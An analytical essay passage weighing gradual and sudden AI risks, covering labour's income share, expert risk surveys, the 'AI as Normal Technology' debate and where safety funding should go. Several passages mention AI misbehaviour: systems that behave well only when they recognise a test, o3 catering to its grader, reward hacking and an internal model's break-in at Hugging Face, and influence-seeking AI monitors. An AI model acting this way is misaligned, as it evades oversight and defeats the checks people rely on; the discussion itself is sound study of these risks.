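Labour's share of income is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because it measures the portion of the economy's income that people earn from work. It has fallen to its lowest level since American records began in 1947, according to Khurana's opinion column *AI Needs to Help Young Workers* (2026). Workers' total pay can still rise while their share falls. If their share dropped from 60% to 50% while the economy grew by 30%, their total pay would rise by about 8%. Workers would then be richer but less important, which would be a mild form of relative disempowerment.

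The figure can't show that AI caused the fall. Weaker competition between companies could also raise profits at workers' expense, and Khurana notes that there is little evidence of the productivity boom that many people expected from AI. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and other capital, which would help determine whether AI was responsible.

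### News sites without readers

Chatbots are also taking readers from news sites. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot is much less likely to click through to the source article than someone using an ordinary search engine. The publisher loses the advertising or subscription revenue that would have helped pay for the reporting.

This matters for more than newspapers, because other institutions rely on what journalists find out. Press reports exposed the delusional spirals of some ChatGPT users before regulators acted. With fewer reporters, a similar harm might stay hidden for longer. Journalism is the clearest current example of something AI may be damaging that society would need in order to correct AI.

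But figures on clicks don't show whether publishers are doing less reporting, and newspapers were losing readers and advertising to the internet long before chatbots. Researchers would need to show that publishers cut reporting because of AI and that those cuts let wrongdoing go unnoticed.

Nobody could point to the day a gradual harm like this occurred. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no defining event. Such a risk would fall outside California's single-incident rule.

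### Is there time to adjust?

Wyonch (2026) argues that fears about Canadian jobs are exaggerated. About 19% of Canadian businesses use AI, up from 12% a year earlier and 6% the year before that, and four in ten say it isn't relevant to what they sell. She also points out that people predicted mass unemployment after every major wave of technology and were wrong each time. Productivity rose, wages followed, and the extra spending created new kinds of work.

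Adoption looks faster in France, where two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by early 2026, mostly in support functions, according to Genre and Parpais. The firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. The survey leaves out very small firms, which probably explains some of the difference from Canada. In both countries, using AI for a few tasks is still far from replacing workers.

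Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier technologies created new work, but they think people could adapt because each machine took over only a narrow set of tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still decided what to calculate. If AI can also make those decisions, and can do whatever new job a displaced worker trains for, people may no longer be able to adapt. This argument depends on the assumption that AI will match people at nearly all mental work. So far the payroll data partly support Wyonch, since employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers, especially experienced ones.

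Economic figures could also stay reassuring until automation is quite advanced. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified projection in which wages rise while AI takes over most tasks, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, economists could learn little about 2040 from good wages in 2030.

Extra time helps only if people use it. In his post on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak contrasts governments' quick reaction to COVID-19 with their slow reaction to climate change. He worries that AI's harms may be more like those of climate change, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not".

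### Voters and concentrated power

Barak has more confidence in voters. Some people fear that AI will create a "permanent underclass" by making human labour worthless, while the people who own AI control most of the wealth. He thinks this can't last in a democracy. Dislike of AI unites American voters in both parties, and if AI hurts most of them economically, the government will have to respond. Economic growth from AI would also help pay for a larger safety net.

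Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voting is enough to preserve human influence. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A safety net would protect people's incomes but not their bargaining power, since the state could cut the payments without losing any taxes or workers. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write and explain the laws.

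Barak's argument depends on democracy surviving, and he isn't confident that it will. An AI system ordered to investigate a president's opponents would not leak the order, blow the whistle or resign. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same point about police and soldiers. Courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may struggle to check a government that uses it to act quickly.

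To solve this, he would give strong AI tools to courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens rather than have AI systems act on their own moral judgment. An AI that leaked classified documents whenever it disapproved would hold a power that nobody had voted to give it, and it would often lack the context to judge. An AI monitor can read a huge number of documents, and a government could let it see more secrets than it would show a human inspector because its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

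This proposal is practical, but it makes human oversight depend on more AI. It works if the monitors are trustworthy, and they might be if their misalignment is bounded, as Barak sees it in current models. If Christiano is right about influence-seeking systems, the monitors could seek influence too, like the systems they inspect.

Measures against sudden risks can further concentrate power. Restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners helped defenders, but it also meant that only a few organisations had access to an unusually capable model. A permanent restriction would give those organisations a lasting advantage. Barak therefore wants restrictions to be narrow and aimed at specific, measurable risks.

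### Can anyone test a slow catastrophe?

The accumulative hypothesis is hard to prove wrong because its supporters can count any bad news as another small shock and any recovery as temporary. Kasirzadeh's own diagram shows a zigzag line of partial recoveries on the way to collapse.

She also answers the related complaint that the process is too complex to track. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should monitor how harms combine, look for early warning signs and build simulations. That is sensible, but a realistic theory still needs to make predictions that could turn out false. For example, it could predict that institutions will take longer and longer to recover from shocks of similar size. If courts, markets and public services still recovered from cyberattacks or waves of layoffs as quickly as before while AI use spread, the hypothesis would look much weaker.

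Even this test could be ambiguous, because a society heading for collapse and one that survives would be hard to tell apart in real data. After ten years in the toy model, the first repairs about 27% of its damage each year and the second about 33%.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas people have historically organised against technologies, fought over them and changed their course. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and give reasons why resistance might fail, but they don't work out how strikes, bans or new political movements would affect the process. In the toy model, resistance would prevent the collapse if it cut the yearly loss by two points soon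 enough.

Jedlička isn't entirely reassured by this, because he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists. He calls that kind of break a "social singularity".

### Many causes at once

Barak thinks it more likely than not that the arrival of advanced AI will go well. If it goes badly, he guesses the cause will be a "hot mess", a combination of problems none of which would be catastrophic alone. He compares this to the First World War, which grew out of tensions between countries and one immediate trigger, although nobody intended a four-year global conflict.

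In his example, people blame AI for large job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the American government panics and stops the public release of new models. This leaves the best systems available only to AI companies and national security agencies. China starts its own secret programme, and each side fears the other. Eventually one of them believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

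This is a guess supported by a story, and Barak says such an outcome is inherently unpredictable. Still, it combines slow and sudden risks more plausibly than a scenario with only one cause. Unemployment and distrust build up gradually, the attack and the war come suddenly, and the attack does so much damage because politics is already in a bad state. Voters respond, as Barak expects, but the government panics and makes things worse. He thinks governments would do much better if they planned their response to job losses before the backlash.

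## Where safety effort should go

A government that prepares for job losses has less money and attention for vaccine factories, network security or research on misaligned models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. The experts estimated how much harm each risk would do by late 2030, first if nobody did anything new about it and then if people made a reasonable effort to reduce it.

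### What reasonable effort leaves behind

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

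Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under "business as usual", where companies and governments keep up what they already do but add nothing aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", where they make practical, cost-effective efforts, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

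The table shows the chance of catastrophe for three of those five and for two risks that fell below 10%.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

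The pragmatic scenario estimates the risk that remains after reasonable effort. Five risks stay above 10% in this scenario, and three of them usually build up gradually: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and concentration of power. This suggests that experts don't think gradual harms are easy to manage. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes them even more powerful.

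The definition of catastrophe partly explains this result. Its financial threshold, a loss of $100 billion over five years, is $20 billion a year, less than 0.1% of the American economy. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would amount to over $10 trillion, more than 100 times that threshold. Slow job losses could therefore count as a catastrophe while doing far less damage than a pandemic.

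The 10% cutoff is also arbitrary. Misalignment fell just below it, and all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations briefly, so one expert may have imagined a liability law and another a filter that blocks questions about viruses. The second scenario therefore covers more than ordinary measures.

These estimates are opinions and may well be too high. Some experts nominated themselves, and all of them rated risks in their own specialities, where they may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Combined that way, 18 risks with a 10% chance of catastrophe each would give an 85% chance of at least one by 2030. The categories also overlap, since a model that helps make a bioweapon belongs under both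 dangerous capabilities and weapons. Forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse disasters, such as 800 million deaths.

The study didn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost, so it doesn't show where additional money should go. A high remaining risk could mean that people need to invent better methods or spend more on existing ones. The size of the reduction is a better guide to where known methods work. By that measure, work on dangerous capabilities and competition between developers looks most promising, since the risk from each fell by about ten percentage points.

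### The argument for treating AI as normal

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of safety effort should go to defences that don't depend on controlling AI models. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but left people in charge.

They argue first that AI changes the economy slowly, because a new method has an effect only after companies build products with it and other organisations change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

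Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep organisations cautious.

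Slow adoption gives people time to find faults. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a system that takes orders too literally would ever get enough power to cause a catastrophe.

They also think people can control a capable system without first making its goals match their own. Operators can give it only the access it needs, stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, and audit what it does. In this view, capability becomes dangerous only when it turns into power, and people can prevent that.

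Competition might push companies to skip such precautions, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that races to cut corners are common and that regulation has ended many of them. In self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo leads the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media went worse, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed harmed someone. Many gradual AI harms are also hard to prove.

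"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against deliberate misuse should be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check incoming messages for suspicious patterns.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the question. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The paper supports funding research on such a risk but not basing drastic laws on it.

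They favour resilience, meaning measures that are useful however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They also favour open model releases and wide access to AI for defence, but admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The opposite policy, limiting powerful AI to a few companies, might help contain such a system but would concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same model.

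Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar view. It draws on careers spent studying environmental warnings, and concludes that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit and that the remedies are less sweeping. It adds that this doesn't make AI safe, since software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

### Restrictions that buy months

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of this argument about jobs but not about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he called the original essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI, but asked what would follow if it were wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he concluded that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation.

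In their reply, a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they conceded that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Their case on misuse therefore depends on the offence–defence balance and on how well society prepares.

They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm before anyone has demonstrated it, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses the normal legislative process. Such measures can be right, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. By this standard, requiring a licence for every new model is more extraordinary than voluntary testing before release, which is mild.

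One objection to strict limits on access is that the limits would have to keep growing. Nuclear controls work as well as they do partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted restrictions to last would have to control open releases, then access to closed models, and eventually what researchers could publish. The American government tried similar restrictions on encryption and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

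Kapoor and Narayanan would rather use the few months to prepare. They want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who find flaws in systems outside the technology industry. Cheap public tools have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match, and they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had them too.

This plan is weak because it needs many organisations to act. Legislatures must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and small hospitals must install the fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, which is one reason restrictions are tempting. A president can often impose them alone. We should therefore compare imperfect restrictions with the resilience that governments will actually pay for, and pandemic preparedness is a discouraging precedent. But restrictions without preparation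 only postpone the problem, so a government that delays a model for six months should be able to say what it will fix in that time.

By November 2026 the argument had shifted towards how AI might affect AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, and resilience as the most neglected part. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced in open-ended research.

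Narayanan (2026) had already said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, for example through AI improving itself. He doesn't expect any single laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work, but he thinks people should take self-improvement seriously.

### The argument that feedback comes too late

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks discontinuity is likely. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most careful users of AI, although the least careful ones determine how quickly it is adopted. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI tools, but one survey found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their employers. In July 2025 an untested update led the chatbot on X to call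 itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model for its own research immediately, without having to retrain hospital staff or rebuild a factory. If that research produces much better models, most of the change could happen before ordinary adoption has got very far. The group expects this change to be very rapid but continuous, and considers it dangerous even without a sudden jump.

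There is some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) reports that METR examined internal evidence from Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous rate. METR's researchers thought AI-assisted research probably explained most of the increase. This fits the worry about self-improvement, but it also fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues, who expect rapid progress on well-defined tasks and think open-ended research is lagging far behind. A model that chose a good research question and answered it without help would be stronger evidence for the worry.

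Another argument is that the first serious failure could be the last. An airline that loses an aircraft can find the fault and correct it in the rest of the fleet. If a failure lets an AI system take lasting control, nobody can correct it afterward. A safety method with a 90% chance of preventing such a failure would still leave a 10% chance of losing control permanently.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a dangerous system must first pass many smaller tests. Those tests will probably catch a robot that breaks traffic laws. They are less useful against a system that behaves well because it recognises a test, and as people run more tests, such systems will make up a larger share of those that pass. During training, OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to its grader's presumed preferences, a mild version of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and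 note that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which no one can do with a human liar.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows that an internal model can cause trouble before cautious customers can reject it. But a properly closed test environment, the kind of ordinary control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would have prevented the break-in.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that slow effects wouldn't make AI normal, because a slow change can still be unlike anything before it. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but finds little reassurance in that about 50 years from now. The essay also disputes their view that people working with AI will keep up with AI alone. For years after losing to a computer as world chess champion, Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer,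 but by around 2013 the person no longer helped.

The same essay compares uncertainty about AI to uncertainty about nuclear war, which more observation won't resolve, rather than to uncertainty about the asteroid. But even the asteroid comparison supports waiting less than it seems to, because a deflection mission takes years to build. If astronomers had needed until 2031 to rule out an impact, governments would have had to start building while the risk was still speculative.

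Alignment research may need the same kind of head start. Suppose researchers need six years to learn how to control very capable systems, while a hospital needs one year to secure its network. Suppose also that the danger is three or ten years away, and that nobody can tell which until a clear warning two years before it.

| When the work starts | Hospital network | Alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- |
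| Now | Ready in either case | Ready only if the danger is ten years away |
| At the warning | Ready in either case | Late in either case |

On these numbers, the hospital loses nothing by waiting for evidence, but waiting makes the research useless. This conclusion depends on early research applying to later systems, which isn't guaranteed. Researchers knew about reward hacking ten years before the Hugging Face break-in, but their knowledge didn't prevent it.

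The AI Futures Project's forecasts would leave little time for either kind of work. According to Daily Maverick, in November 2026 the project's researchers expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A forecast like this can easily be wrong by years, but the point about preparation would still hold because institutions also take years to build.

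Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where AI reaches people through products, since buyers, courts and regulators can respond to what goes wrong. But their critics are more convincing about systems that AI companies use for their own research, because no one in those groups would see a failure in time. Saeri and colleagues likewise conclude that action by users, or by companies that build on a model, would come too late or be too small to prevent the most severe harms.

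### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the complaint that warnings about extinction distract from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People still worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

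Polls from autumn 2026 also suggest that people can hold both worries. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes figures from the pollster David Shor, in which 80% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within ten years, and 64% said the same of a threat to humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, even after a surge of interest.

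That surge followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, contrasts the attention he got with the few headlines about that summer's hacks by AI agents. They consider such warnings sincere but wrong, and think the warnings hurt the cause of AI safety by pushing better-supported risks out of the news. An experiment that shows people headlines can't test this, because participants read whatever the researchers give them, while an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about hospital security.

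The newsletter also credits effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, with drawing attention to pandemic preparation. People who disagree completely about superintelligence could campaign together for more spending on pandemic preparation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the safety movement has made such alliances harder by working mainly through researchers, executives and policymakers and deliberately leaving the public out.

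People can worry about both biased hiring and engineered viruses, but money and staff devoted to one are unavailable for the other. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 that safety research concentrated on harmful capabilities and that researchers knew strikingly little about how attackers actually used AI. They gave no figures for how funding was divided, so their claim about where research concentrated is an informed impression.

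Companies' published lists of risks also give some idea of their priorities. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* finds companies surprisingly diligent at mapping risks, and compares their safety and compliance documents to see how they choose among them. OpenAI, for example, lists manipulation for regulators but not in its own framework. These lists don't show how many people work on each risk. If companies published the number of staff and the computing they devote to each one, outsiders could check whether resilience or present harms are really being neglected.

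Work on sudden risks and work on gradual ones probably compete less for staff than for money. Few alignment researchers would otherwise enforce discrimination law, and few employment lawyers could study a model's internal workings. Philanthropists and legislators can move between the two more easily, so the argument that one distracts from the other applies mainly to them.

### Matching the work to the harm

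Different harms need different kinds of work, and some work helps with several at once. In the table, "main" marks the work that would probably reduce a harm most, and "helps" marks useful support. These ratings are judgments based on the evidence for each harm.

| Harm | Product fixes and liability | Resilience | Capability testing | Alignment research | Institutional reform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
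| False answers and biased decisions | Main | | | Helps | Helps |
| Chatbots and users in distress | Main | | | Helps | Helps |
| Deepfakes and political persuasion | Helps | Main | Helps | | Helps |
| Cyberattacks | Helps | Main | Main | | Helps |
| Biological weapons | Helps | Main | Main | | Helps |
| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | Helps | Helps | Main | Main | |
| Slow loss of jobs and influence | | Helps | | | Main |

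Resilience, which includes patched networks, vaccine factories and courts that can withstand a shock, helps with five of the seven harms. This supports the view that it deserves more money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for resilience work, including work on the supply chains that an attack depends on, recovery afterwards, and teaching people to recognise scams and AI propaganda.

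Alignment research helps with fewer harms, but that count understates its value because loss of control could be worse than all the everyday harms combined. Better security can't fully replace a model that doesn't try to break in. Alignment research also applies to products people already use, such as when developers train a model to admit ignorance or not to flatter someone in crisis.

Even perfect alignment would not prevent some harms, because a company could use a completely obedient model to replace its staff or manipulate voters. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) therefore recommends that developers and institutions keep watching how AI systems affect society after release, instead of relying on a single certificate. It cites a proposal to test groups of AI agents that share computing power, to see whether rules, monitoring and penalties stop them from overusing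 it and help them recover from failures.

Capability testing improves safety only if someone acts on the results. If testers find that a model can break into hospital computer systems, that should lead to stronger safeguards, or at least to earlier help for hospitals. But the company that runs the test often also pays for the safeguards and loses money if it delays the release. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts assigned AI developers and governments the most responsibility for nearly every risk and judged users and the public most vulnerable. Liability, insurance or mandatory standards could make developers bear more of the cost of a failure. They would also help a careful company whose rivals would otherwise gain from its caution.

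Institutional reform is the slowest of the five kinds of work and the easiest to put off, since no single model release makes it urgent. It needs an early start for the same reason alignment research does. A government can't quickly create a labour agency, a well-staffed court or a trusted election authority after discovering it needs one.
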